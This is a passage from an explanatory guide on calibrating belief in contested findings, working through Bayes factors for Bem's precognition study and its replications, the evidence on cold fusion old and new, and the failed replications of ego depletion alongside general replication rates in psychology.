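The trial counts make it possible to compare the strength of the two results. Suppose that precognition, if real, gives a hit rate *h*. The Bayes factor for precognition over chance is then:

**(*h* ÷ 0.5)^hits × ((1 − *h*) ÷ 0.5)^misses**

Bem's participants had 828 hits and 732 misses. With *h* at 0.5307, the factor is 1.0614^828 × 0.9386^732, or about 19. No other value of *h* gives a noticeably higher factor, so this experiment can contribute at most about 19 to 1. This exceeds the limit of 8 that Sellke and colleagues' formula gives for p = .01, because the hypothesis here was fitted to the result.

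Nobody would have predicted a hit rate of exactly 53.07 per cent before the experiment. A fairer calculation spreads the hypothesis's probability over a range of hit rates and averages the factor across them. In their reply to Wagenmakers, Bem and his two co-authors proposed putting 90 per cent of the probability on hit rates between 50 and 71 per cent, with the most weight near 50. Kekecs and colleagues used the same range in one of their tests. The figures in the table are based on these assumptions for both experiments, and on the assumption that every guess is independent.

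| Hit rate if precognition is real | Bem: 828 hits in 1,560 trials | Transparent Psi Project: 18,876 hits in 37,836 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 53.07% | 19 to 1 for precognition | about 10³³ to 1 for chance |
| Exactly 51% | 5 to 1 for precognition | about 10,000 to 1 for chance |
| Exactly 50.2% | 1.4 to 1 for precognition | 1.9 to 1 for chance |
| The range Bem and his co-authors proposed | 3.4 to 1 for precognition | 72 to 1 for chance |
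| Any rate from 50% to 100%, all equally likely | 1.2 to 1 for precognition | about 210 to 1 for chance |

Bem's result is weak evidence under every assumption except the one fitted to it. The new result is strong evidence for chance unless the supposed effect is tiny. *The Psi of Eros* (Wagenmakers, 2023) gives a figure of about 180 to 1 in favour of chance over an effect of roughly Bem's size. This is much lower than 10³³ because it allows for the uncertainty in Bem's estimate, which includes hit rates only slightly above 50 per cent.

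The two experiments together favour chance by about 51 to 1, using the range that Bem and his co-authors proposed. A user who started with a generous 1 per cent prior for this effect should have moved to about 3 per cent after Bem's experiment, and to about 0.02 per cent after both.

### Proponents' responses and the later replications

Wagenmakers reports that several proponents accepted the result and wrote in an online forum that they had revised their views. He calls this admirable and wonders whether he would have changed his own mind if the study had favoured Bem. He suspects he would still have thought a flaw in the protocol more likely. A sceptic in that position should be able to name the flaw and a further test that would rule it out.

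Others objected to the design. According to *Transparent Psi Project*, an entry in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, Tressoldi blamed the use of unselected participants in an ordinary state of mind. Bem had reported his effect under much the same conditions, though this objection could explain why some other experiment might succeed. The parapsychologist Dean Radin argued that very strict preregistration and recording are unsuitable for subtle psychological effects, because observing such effects may change them. If psi disappears whenever researchers take precautions against error, no experiment can distinguish it from error, so the looser experiments that seem to support it lose their value as evidence.

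The statistician Andrew Gelman had declined to join the project for a different reason. He thought preregistration would not fix small effects and poor measurements. He also saw a 5 per cent chance of a significant result by luck alone, which would cause more confusion. The project's stricter thresholds made a false positive very unlikely, but his warning fits what happened next.

Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, including Kekecs, ran the experiment online three more times, with 26,483 participants (*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, 2025). In the first study, the main group scored 49.48 per cent, which did not support Bem. But the score was lower than chance would usually produce (two-sided p = .042), so the researchers preregistered a second study to see whether this would recur. It did, with 49.65 per cent in 127,000 trials (p =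 .013).

At this point, a proponent could have announced a successful preregistered replication. Some might have explained it as "precognitive avoidance", meaning that people sense an erotic picture and steer away from it. The researchers instead ran a third study, in which participants scored 50.07 per cent over 217,800 trials. This result is roughly 8,000 times more probable under chance than under the 49.61 per cent rate they had expected from the first two studies. They also replaced the participants with a random number generator in all three studies and found no bias in the procedure.

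Walleczek and colleagues say the cause of the second result is still unknown, but they consider a statistical or methodological fluke more plausible than psi. A hypothesis that counts scores either above or below 50 per cent as successes is also more likely to succeed by luck. If a user presents only the second study, an assistant that checks only whether the result was preregistered and significant will miss the larger study in the same paper.

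The laboratory project and all the erotic trials from the three online studies together give 458,308 guesses, of which 49.89 per cent were correct. This result is about 2,000 times more probable if participants were guessing at chance than if their true hit rate was 50.2 per cent, an effect that the laboratory project alone could easily have missed. The calculation assumes that online and laboratory participants would show the same effect.

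### How confident an assistant can be

An assistant can be almost certain that people do not guess the curtain correctly 51 per cent of the time or more. It should be somewhat less certain about Bem's other experiments, which nobody has tested as thoroughly. But they came from the same research programme, and the type of experiment with the best record in the meta-analysis failed when researchers controlled the known sources of bias.

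The ganzfeld evidence is harder to judge, because the Walleczek and Kekecs studies did not test telepathy. Taken at face value, a Bayes factor of 89.5 would raise a prior of one in a million to about one in 11,000, and a prior of one in a thousand to about 8 per cent. The factor is probably too high, because Tressoldi and Storm assumed a positive effect of around 0.1 when earlier analyses of many of the same studies had already found effects of about that size. An assistant can reasonably put the probability that any form of psi is real below 1 per cent, as long as it tells the user that this figure depends heavily on the prior and that the ganzfeld results have no single agreed explanation.

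The assistant should also tell the user about the failed replications, which are easy to miss. Journalists around the world reported Bem's findings, but French, a sceptical member of the panel, wrote in the magazine article *The Transparent Psi Project* of having seen no media reports of the null result. A general web search could therefore return far more about the original claim than about the failed replication.

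Tressoldi and Storm recommend a kind of experiment that could change this assessment, with selected participants, a partner acting as sender, and preregistration, using the Transparent Psi Project as a model. They estimate an effect of 0.14 under those conditions, or about 31 per cent hits in a four-choice test. If a laboratory found this rate over 750 trials, the data would be about 1,000 times more probable at 31 per cent than at chance. One such result would mainly be a reason to look for an error. If three or four laboratories obtained it separately, with proponents and sceptics agreeing on the design and sceptics running some sessions, the assistant should stop calling telepathy very improbable.

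## Cold fusion, where failed replications sit beside active research

Suppose a user writes, "Cold fusion turned out to be real. *Nature* published a paper in 2025 showing that electrochemistry increases fusion in palladium." The paper exists and its result looks sound, but it is barely relevant to the claim that made cold fusion famous. No experiment like the Transparent Psi Project has settled that claim. Most early attempts to replicate the original result failed, some laboratories still report positive results, and governments have recently funded more research. People use "cold fusion" for several different claims, some of which have far better evidence than others.

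### What Fleischmann and Pons reported

On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, powers the sun. They had passed a current through heavy water, in which deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron) replaces ordinary hydrogen. The current split the water and drove deuterium into a palladium electrode, which absorbs it readily. They said the cell gave off more heat than the electricity and known chemical reactions could explain.

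This "excess heat" is the difference between the heat measured and the heat expected, so a mistake in either can create it. Suppose a cell runs at 5 volts and half an ampere, and so consumes 2.5 watts. Splitting the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen gas uses about 0.77 watts, and the other 1.73 watts should appear as heat. If the gases recombine inside the cell instead of escaping, they release up to 0.77 watts of additional heat. A researcher who assumed all the gas had escaped could then report up to about 45 per cent excess heat without any fusion.

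Fleischmann and Pons thought the heat was too great for a chemical reaction and proposed a nuclear cause. But nuclei repel each other, and at room temperature they have only about a fortieth of an electronvolt of energy to overcome that repulsion. Known fusion reactions need around 2,000 electronvolts to happen often enough to measure, which corresponds to a temperature above 20 million degrees.

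Fusion would also have left obvious traces. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce a neutron about half the time and a proton and tritium (radioactive hydrogen) nearly all the rest. Reactions producing one watt of heat would release about 850 billion neutrons a second. Someone standing a metre away would exceed a radiation worker's usual yearly limit in under ten seconds. Fleischmann and Pons reported neutrons, but far too few to explain the heat.

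Proponents later suggested that nearly every fusion in the metal produces ordinary helium and passes its energy to the palladium as heat. Physicists know this reaction, but it normally happens in about one in ten million fusions and emits a gamma ray. The proposal deserves a very low prior because it requires nuclei to fuse far more often than expected, form different products and release their energy in a different way.

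### The failures of 1989 and the two government reviews

Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, write from the perspective of cold fusion researchers, and two of them work on a government-funded project in the field. They acknowledge that most groups failed to reproduce the effect. Five weeks after the announcement, Nathan Lewis and other Caltech researchers presented criticisms that turned many physicists against cold fusion. Lewis objected that parts of the cell might be hotter than others, that the palladium might store chemical energy and release it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few control experiments. Messinger and colleagues also concede that the two chemists blundered over the gamma rays they reported.

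In November 1989, a panel of the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence that the reported heat would lead to a useful energy source. It advised against special funding but supported modest spending on careful experiments, including some with closed cells that recombine all the gas. The physicist Norman Ramsey, one of the panel's two chairs, threatened to resign unless the report began with a preamble he had drafted. In it, he conceded that the panel could not categorically prove or disprove every claim, and noted that believers could always dismiss a failed experiment as one that hadn't worked "for unknown reasons". John Huizenga, the other chair, later wrote that the panel had accepted the preamble to avoid losing Ramsey.

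The department held a second review in 2004, when 18 reviewers assessed a survey that researchers in the field had written. Six were at least "somewhat convinced" that nuclear reactions had occurred, and nearly all thought funding agencies should consider well-designed individual proposals. Nine of the reviewers attended a meeting at the laboratory of Michael McKubre, a leading experimenter in the field, who described that group as almost uniformly positive. But at least three of the nine were not even somewhat convinced of a nuclear cause, since only six of all 18 reviewers were.

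A user could misuse either review. Saying "the government debunked it twice" leaves out the recommendations for more research. Saying "a third of the government's experts believed it" leaves out the word "somewhat", the other two thirds of the experts, and the fact that proponents wrote the survey.

### The Google-funded search

In 2015, Google began assembling a group of about 30 researchers from several universities and a national laboratory to re-examine cold fusion. Berlinguette says in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that they wanted to produce credible new data rather than validate past claims. They pursued three lines of work and published their results in *Nature* in 2019.

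The first concerned palladium. McKubre had reported in the 1990s that excess heat appeared only when the metal held more than about 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom. The Google group tried many kinds of electrode in water, and all but one sample stayed below that level. In Discover Magazine's *What Is Cold Fusion?*, Berlinguette explains that such highly loaded palladium is unstable and hard to hold steady long enough to measure reliably.

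The group also tested later claims that nickel powder produces at least 10 per cent excess heat when heated with a hydrogen-rich compound. They built calorimeters (instruments that measure heat) that worked at up to 1,200°C, and tested 420 samples over 16 months. In every condition they tried, heat output matched energy input to within about 8 per cent. They also fired pulses of deuterium ions at palladium wires to check a report of unexpected tritium. They detected neutrons from ordinary fusion, but no extra tritium.

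These results count heavily against a 10 per cent effect in the nickel recipes they tested. They are much weaker evidence about palladium, because the group could not reliably create the conditions that proponents consider necessary. The group concluded that continued scepticism was justified but that 1989 might have been too early to close the case. An assistant that reports only "Google tested cold fusion and it failed" would overstate what the study ruled out.

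### A sound paper cited for the wrong conclusion

The user's *Nature* paper came from Berlinguette's laboratory in August 2025. Kuo-Yi Chen and colleagues built a small particle accelerator that fires deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target. Some of the ions lodge in the metal, and later ions hit them and fuse. The researchers measured the fusion rate by counting neutrons. The rate rose as deuterium built up in the target, then levelled off. When the researchers switched on an electrochemical cell on the other side of the target to push in more deuterium from heavy water, neutron production rose by 15 per cent.

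The device is far from producing net power. Nature Asia gives its output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. Fusion would have to increase by a factor of about 15 billion to break even, and electrochemistry increased it by a factor of 1.15. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) likewise reports that the process uses far more energy than it produces.

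The experiment also lacked the features that made the 1989 claim so surprising. An accelerator supplied the energy that brought the nuclei together, whereas Fleischmann and Pons had only an electrochemical cell. The fusion produced neutrons, as nuclear physics predicts, and the researchers did not look for excess heat. The electrochemistry helped by packing more deuterium into the target, which gave the incoming ions more nuclei to hit.

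An assistant should judge how far the paper supports the user's claim by asking how probable the result would be if Fleischmann and Pons had been wrong. More deuterium in the target should produce more collisions whether or not they were right, so the Bayes factor for the 1989 claim is close to 1. The result is still strong evidence that electrochemical loading can increase fusion in a bombarded target.

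News coverage makes this mistake easy to make. The science writer Philip Ball wrote that Berlinguette's team "has now been vindicated", meaning their view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. Someone skimming the article could think he meant cold fusion itself. An assistant should accept the 15 per cent result and explain why the user's conclusion doesn't follow from it. Agreeing with the user would be capitulation, and calling the paper pseudoscience because it mentions cold fusion would be reflexive dismissal.

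### ARPA-E's programme and the news of 2026

The US government returned to the subject in 2021, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), the part of the Department of Energy that funds risky energy research, held a workshop on "low-energy nuclear reactions", a name many researchers now use instead of cold fusion. According to Messinger and colleagues, the agency said the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. The agency called this a stalemate, because researchers needed better evidence to get funding and needed funding to get better evidence.

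ARPA-E (2022) offered about $10 million for projects lasting up to 30 months, and it chose eight in February 2023. In the U.S. Department of Energy's announcement, the agency's director said the teams would find out whether the area showed promise or whether they could "conclusively show that it does not". The grants are therefore evidence that officials thought cold fusion was worth investigating, but not that they believed it was real. ARPA-E encouraged applicants to look for radiation more than heat, since heat measurements are easier to get wrong and don't by themselves indicate a nuclear cause.

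Messinger and colleagues cite early work by Micah Karahadian's group as a sign that the programme was succeeding. The group's full paper, *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026), came out in July. The group fired deuterium ions at palladium and titanium foils at much lower energies than Chen had used, from 6,500 electronvolts down to 250. Fusion should become exponentially rarer as the energy falls, but below about 2,000 electronvolts the rate stopped falling. At the lowest energies, it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate expected for bare nuclei.

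Even 10¹⁸ times the expected fusion rate at such energies is very little, because the expected rate is so close to zero. The paper states that fusion rates in solids are "not presently relevant for energy production", though a user could easily mistake that figure for an energy breakthrough. Physicists already knew that electrons in a metal partly shield nuclei from each other, but standard models of this shielding don't predict a plateau. The evidence for the plateau comes from protons alone, because the neutron measurements confirmed the results only at the higher energies. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

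One control is more relevant to Fleischmann and Pons's claim. When Karahadian and colleagues loaded the foils with deuterium from heavy water but turned off the ion beam, they found no fusion signal above background. Ordinary fusion producing only a millionth of a watt would release about 850,000 neutrons a second. The control doesn't rule out an unknown reaction that makes heat without radiation, because the experiment wasn't designed to measure heat.

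In August 2026, Berkeley Lab (2026) offered to license a method for producing fusion in metals "at ambient temperatures". The method triggers fusion with alpha particles from a radioactive source, which have energies of millions of electronvolts, so only the metal is at room temperature. This makes it different from the 1989 claim, despite the similar wording. The notice is also an advertisement for a technology rather than a published experiment.

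The name "cold fusion" can mislead, because physicists also use it for fusion caused by muons, heavy relatives of the electron that draw nuclei together. Nobody disputes that this works, and Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) describes a thriving research programme with exotic atoms containing muons, though one that won't solve the energy crisis. An assistant should check which kind of fusion a user's source is about.

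The ARPA-E projects had a 30-month limit and have probably ended, so an assistant should look for their final reports before telling a user what the programme found.

### The researchers' best reply

Messinger and colleagues argue that most of the failures in 1989 were not replications. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a short paper, which omitted or only vaguely described how they prepared the palladium, loaded it and calibrated the cell, so other groups had to improvise. Two pieces of palladium can also differ in internal structure and history, and the original experimenters may not have known which differences mattered. Messinger and colleagues make the same complaint about the Google group.

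They also point out that some tests were too small. Fleischmann and Pons reportedly saw excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes, and a well-known failed attempt at MIT tested only one. Even if the effect were real, that test would have failed 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so its failure is almost no evidence against the claim. A laboratory following the original procedure would have needed 14 to 29 electrodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the effect.

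This is a good defence against any single failure, but if differences in procedure disqualify the failures, they also disqualify nearly all the other successes as replications. McKubre knew of only one team, led by Lonchampt, that had attempted an exact replication. That team reported in 1996 that excess heat was at most 5 per cent of the input below 70°C, about 10 per cent at higher temperatures, and up to 150 per cent at boiling. The largest figure comes from boiling cells, where calculating the heat requires knowing how much water turned to steam. Droplets that left the cell as liquid but were counted as steam would make the heat look greater than it was.

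Proponents can avoid explaining away every failure if they say in advance which conditions produce the effect. At a conference in 1993, for example, American and Japanese groups reported that heat almost always appeared once the palladium held more than about 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. A failure above that threshold would count against them, so a test of the claim would meet Nosek and Errington's standard for a genuine replication. But nearly three decades later, ARPA-E still knew of no experiment that worked on demand. That may be because the material is unstable or because the effect doesn't exist.

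Messinger and colleagues' other main argument is that a cheap, clean source of energy would be so valuable that scientists should have kept the question open unless they had convincing evidence against it. They blame *Nature* in particular for encouraging ridicule, which made researchers afraid to look again. The potential benefit is a reasonable argument for funding some research, since a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth a few million dollars, but it doesn't make cold fusion more likely to be real. An assistant can tell a user that the work deserves funding but will probably find nothing.

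### Separate confidence levels for three claims

The question "Is cold fusion real?" combines at least three claims: that anomalous heat sometimes occurs, that its cause is nuclear, and that it can supply useful power. Each claim depends on the one before it, so it can't be more probable than that one. The figures in the table are rough judgements, and the middle column assumes that the claim in the row above is true.

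| Claim | If the previous claim is true | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the excess heat is real | – | 5% |
| Its cause is nuclear | 20% | 1% |
| It can supply useful power | 10% | 0.1% |

Experimenters almost certainly do sometimes record more heat than they can explain, since there are hundreds of such reports. The 5 per cent is for the stronger claim that some of this heat would remain after correcting every measurement error and accounting for all the known chemistry. In its favour, Robert Duncan, a specialist in measuring energy, went to an Israeli laboratory as a sceptic in 2009 for a television programme and left after two days convinced that the excess heat was real.

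On the other hand, hundreds of reports count for less if many of the experiments share weaknesses, and nobody knows how many negative results went unpublished. Messinger and colleagues think error and ordinary chemistry probably don't explain everything. Someone who trusts the best heat measurements more could reasonably start at 20 per cent, but with the same middle column would still put the chance of useful power at 0.4 per cent.

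Even if the heat is real, it could come from an unrecognised chemical process or from energy the metal had stored earlier. To show a nuclear cause, researchers would need to find radiation or new elements in amounts that match the heat. Helium is the obvious product to look for, but a small air leak could give a false result. At one watt for a day, the reaction that proponents suggest would make only as much helium as 160 millilitres of ordinary air contains. The theory is also incomplete. Messinger and colleagues concede that the well-established effects of a metal's electrons on fusion are too weak to explain most of the reported results.

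The papers by Chen and Karahadian support a fourth claim, that a metal's condition affects fusion when ions bombard the metal. An assistant can be confident of this claim, but less confident of the new plateau. It should only slightly raise its estimate of the probability that the 1989 heat had a nuclear cause, because even Karahadian's slowest ions had about 10,000 times the energy of a nucleus at room temperature.

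The claim of useful power has the least support of the three, despite commercial interest. The Japanese company Clean Planet has been working with a boiler manufacturer since 2021 and won a one-billion-yen grant from Tokyo's government in 2025. Investors and officials may have seen unpublished data, but they may also be betting on a small chance of a large return. Messinger and colleagues, who admire the company, write that it has yet to release a working prototype.

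In *Cold Fusion & LENR*, Ventura (2026) describes an interview in which the physicist Jean-Paul Biberian reported 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of metal powder. An assistant should ask how long the heat lasted. Burning 10 grams of petrol would supply 10 watts for about 13 hours, so a short run wouldn't rule out chemistry. Sustaining 10 watts for a month would take more than 50 times as much energy. If the powder stayed hot for that long without an outside power supply, and other laboratories replicated the result, neither chemistry nor a badly calibrated instrument would be a plausible explanation.

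## Psychology findings that failed to replicate

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Unlike psi and cold fusion, which most specialists doubted from early on, it was one of social psychology's most admired ideas for nearly two decades. A user who studied psychology in those years may have learned it as fact, and could show an assistant a famous paper, a meta-analysis and a textbook that all support it. Much of what the assistant learned in training may support it too, so the assistant can go wrong by trusting a consensus that has since broken down.

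### The rise of ego depletion

*Ego depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) described an experiment in which some participants had to eat radishes and leave tempting chocolates alone. They then gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who had not had to resist anything. In another experiment, people who suppressed their emotions did worse on anagrams afterwards. The paper, which has nearly 4,000 citations, suggested that all these acts of will use up the same inner resource.

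A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues put the average effect of ego depletion at d = 0.62. If scores follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of rested people would do better than the average depleted person. Publication bias could have inflated that figure, so researchers organised preregistered experiments in which many laboratories followed the same procedure.

Hagger himself led the first of these. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) combined 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found an effect size of 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The experiment it replicated had reported 0.69, according to Discover.

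### The defenders' objections

Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, two leading proponents, replied that the 2016 project had used a new and mostly untested task. They had approved it, but Discover quotes them as saying they felt under pressure and never meant to endorse it as a definitive test. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister adds that the organisers turned down his preferred procedures because they wanted something quick to run on a computer, and then shortened the task they chose. In his view, participants never became depleted, so the project hardly tested the theory.

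People often find fault with a method only after seeing the result, but this objection led to a testable prediction that the effect would return with better tasks. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on depletion to propose tasks and let the participating laboratories choose among them. In one version, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page. Those in the depletion group then had to break the habit by following a complicated new rule, and everyone finished with puzzles that were mostly unsolvable. In the other, the depletion group wrote a story without using the letters A or N, and everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

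The project had 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. The depletion group rated its first task as much harder (d = 1.64), so the tasks demanded effort. But the effect on later self-control was only 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were 4.4 times more probable under the hypothesis of no effect than under one centred on an effect of 0.30.

That analysis left out 30 per cent of the participants under rules fixed in advance, mostly for making too many errors, not being native speakers or using their phones. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Baumeister, apparently referring to this project, says an editor had the authors bury the positive result in a supplement. But the result is in the paper's abstract, and the preregistered analysis should come first. Even with everyone included, the effect was about an eighth of the one in the 2010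 meta-analysis.

A harder objection to answer is that the tasks may have been difficult without being exhausting, since the depletion group felt only slightly more tired than the other group (d = 0.24). Vohs and colleagues found signs of a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue, and Baumeister cites a similar reanalysis of the 2016 data. This evidence is weak because participants were not randomly assigned to feel tired. People who tire easily may do worse on the next task regardless of what they did before it.

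Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, gave the idea a stronger test by making the first task much longer. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding exercise in controlling their eye movements, then did a task that required responding to some signals and holding back on others. Across 14 samples, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35 and hardly varied between samples.

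| Project | Laboratories or samples | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, short computer task | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 2021, colour-naming task | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| 2021, letter and writing tasks | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| 2025, 30–40 minutes of demanding work | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The second row comes from *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), which found a statistically significant effect. The weighted average effect size of the first three projects is about 0.07, which would mean that around 53 per cent of rested people do better than the average depleted person. Brief acts of self-control may therefore have a tiny effect, far smaller than the one that made the theory famous.

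### What an assistant can now say about willpower

Baumeister considers the matter settled in his favour and counts the four projects as two complete successes and two partial ones. He judges them by whether an effect reached significance, and the 0.10 effect did. He also argues that if the hundreds of positive studies were flukes, there should be just as many showing that people do better when depleted. That would be true if journals published every study, but researchers who expected depletion had little reason to write up the opposite result, so selective reporting would also leave a one-sided literature.

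Michael Inzlicht took part in the 2021 project with Vohs and has worked with Dang. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he accepts the 2025 result but thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. He argues that tired people become less willing, rather than less able, to make an effort. He adds that the new result can't support the large majority of the thousand or so earlier studies, because they used brief tasks. Researchers would have to test each of those studies' claims again.

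An assistant should tell the user that a few minutes of self-control has little or no effect on self-control afterwards. It can say that half an hour or more of hard mental work probably does impair self-control somewhat, and give this a probability of perhaps 80 per cent until a separate team repeats the 2025 experiment. It should leave open whether the cause is a limited resource, since a loss of motivation would produce the same scores.

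The user may reply with a recent peer-reviewed source, such as *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review that defends the theory of ego depletion and states that its replicability "has now been well established". But Replication Index's *Is Ego-Depletion Resistant to Replication Failures?* (2022) found that papers on ego depletion kept appearing, and citations kept rising, after two large replications had failed. So an assistant can't judge whether a finding replicates by how recently or how often people cite it.

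### How often published findings replicate

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008. Of the 97 that had originally found a significant effect, 36 per cent did so again. Later projects in psychology and neighbouring fields brought the overall replication rate to about half.

The largest recent replication effort is SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the usual criterion, a significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated. Among the 58 psychology papers, 49.0 per cent replicated. In a separate project on health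 behaviour, 46 per cent of 41 claims replicated, according to the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that helped run SCORE.

Some replications miss real effects, and some successful ones repeat a flaw in the original study, so these rates don't mean that half of published findings are false. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their results and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent.

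Suppose an original study with 100 participants finds d = 0.50 (p = .01), and a replication with 625 participants finds d = 0.10 (p = .21). The replication fails by the usual criterion because it isn't significant. It also fails if the original effect has to fall within the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval, which runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. But pooling the two studies gives an average effect of about 0.16 (p = .04), which counts as a success if only the pooled effect has to be significant.

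The 74.8 per cent in SCORE came from this kind of pooling, and publication bias in the original studies can inflate that figure. An assistant should therefore give the user the original and replication effect sizes instead of only saying whether a finding "replicated". In SCORE, the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

An assistant can use the original p-value to adjust the average replication rate for a particular paper. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often a significant psychology result would be significant again in a new study of the same size. They put the chance at 22 per cent for a finding with p = .05 and 37 per cent for p = .01. It reaches 80 per cent only when the p-value is about .00005. SCORE's average is higher than the first two figures partly because its replications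 were usually larger than the original studies.

### Why one failed replication may show little

A small study can easily miss a real effect because its power is low. In the 2021 project by Vohs and colleagues, the average laboratory had about 68 participants left after exclusions. If the true effect were 0.30, a laboratory of that size would get a significant result only about 23 per cent of the time.

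If there were no effect, the study would fail to find one in the predicted direction 97.5 per cent of the time. A failure therefore favours no effect over an effect of 0.30 by a Bayes factor of 0.975 ÷ 0.77, or about 1.3. The table shows how this changes with the size of the study, for a reader who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Participants | Chance of detecting d = 0.30 | Bayes factor of a failure | Probability of the effect after a failure |
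|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 23% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 350 | 80% | 4.9 | 17% |
| 700 | 98% | 44 | 2% |

A single laboratory's result can be misleading. The 36 laboratories' estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, about as much variation as chance alone would produce. One of the 36 found a significant effect of 0.54. A user who presented only that result could truthfully call it a successful preregistered replication by an independent team.

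Low power also explains why effects tend to shrink when studies are repeated. With 68 participants, a measured effect must be about 0.48 or more to be significant. If the true effect is 0.30, every significant result from a study of that size will be at least 60 per cent too large. A replication team that plans its sample around the published figure will recruit too few people.

A successful replication is usually more informative than a failed one. Vu and Faridani estimate a 16 per cent chance that the true effect is close to zero in an economics experiment with p = .05. A failed replication of the same size raises this only to 21 per cent, while a successful one lowers it to 2 per cent. So if an assistant's only evidence against a finding is one small failed replication, it should lower its confidence slightly and say that the test was weak.

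### A scale of replication status

The percentages in the table are rough judgements, informed by the rates above, of how likely a large, careful new study would be to find an effect big enough to matter. They apply to claims that were fairly plausible to begin with. Claims with a very low prior, such as precognition, would get far lower percentages.

| Replication status | Wording an assistant could use | Rough confidence |
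|---|---|---|
| Untested | "One study found this, and I know of no attempt to repeat it." | 25–60% |
| Repeated by the same team | "The original researchers found it again, but nobody else has confirmed it." | 40–65% |
| Repeated independently | "Other researchers have found it too." | 80–95% |
| Mixed | "Good studies disagree." | 30–60% |
| Smaller on repetition | "The effect is probably real but much weaker than first reported." | 70–90% for a weak effect, under 10% for the original size |
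| Failed in large preregistered tests | "Large tests found little or no effect." | 5–10% |
| Retracted | "The journal has withdrawn this paper, so it can't support the claim." | Whatever the remaining evidence supports |

If no one has tried to replicate a finding, the assistant should start near the general replication rate of about half and adjust for the p-value and sample size. A successful replication by the same team makes a chance result less likely, but the team may have repeated its own mistakes.

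Independent repetition guards against this and justifies much more confidence. One example is anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates towards it. People who are first asked whether Mount Everest is taller than 2,000 feet guess a much lower height than people who are first asked about 45,500 feet. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated anchoring experiments with 36 groups of participants and found larger effects than the original. An assistant would be wrong to hedge about this finding out of a general distrust of psychology.

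When results are mixed, the assistant should look for a difference between the studies that might explain them, such as sample size or method. In a 1988 experiment, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile. Seventeen laboratories repeated this in 2016 and found almost no effect. In 2022, a larger collaboration found that people felt somewhat happier when they posed or copied a smile, but its results for the pen were inconclusive. An assistant can say that smiling may improve mood slightly and that the pen experiment is poor evidence for it.

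If an effect is smaller in replications, the assistant should check whether the user's plan still makes sense. A training course that seemed worth its cost at d = 0.60 may not be at d = 0.10. Large preregistered replications that fail to find an effect justify low confidence in it because they can detect modest effects and leave little room for selective reporting. They count against the effect only under the conditions they tested, so the assistant should give separate answers about ego depletion for brief tasks and long ones.

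A retraction removes a paper from the evidence but doesn't prove its claim false. If the paper was the only support for the claim, the assistant should consider the claim as likely as it would have without the paper. If the journal found fraud, the assistant should also be wary of the same researchers' other papers on the subject.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Nobody has tried to replicate most findings, so it would help if an assistant could predict which ones would replicate. People can do this to some extent. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two methods of collecting human forecasts in the SCORE programme were right at best 76 and 78 per cent of the time. The methods were structured group discussion and a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a finding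 replicates. Three automated methods in the programme were not consistently effective.

Researchers often grade forecasts of whether a finding will replicate with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the finding replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

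Vu and Faridani's statistical model, which uses the original test results, scored 0.216 at predicting whether 70 studies would replicate, and prediction markets scored 0.220 (lower is better). The gap is too small to show that the model is better, and the markets did better on the social science studies. But the model did about as well as experts who could read the papers, so a paper's basic statistics seem to hold much of the useful information. Both scores are only modestly better than giving every study a 50 per cent chance.

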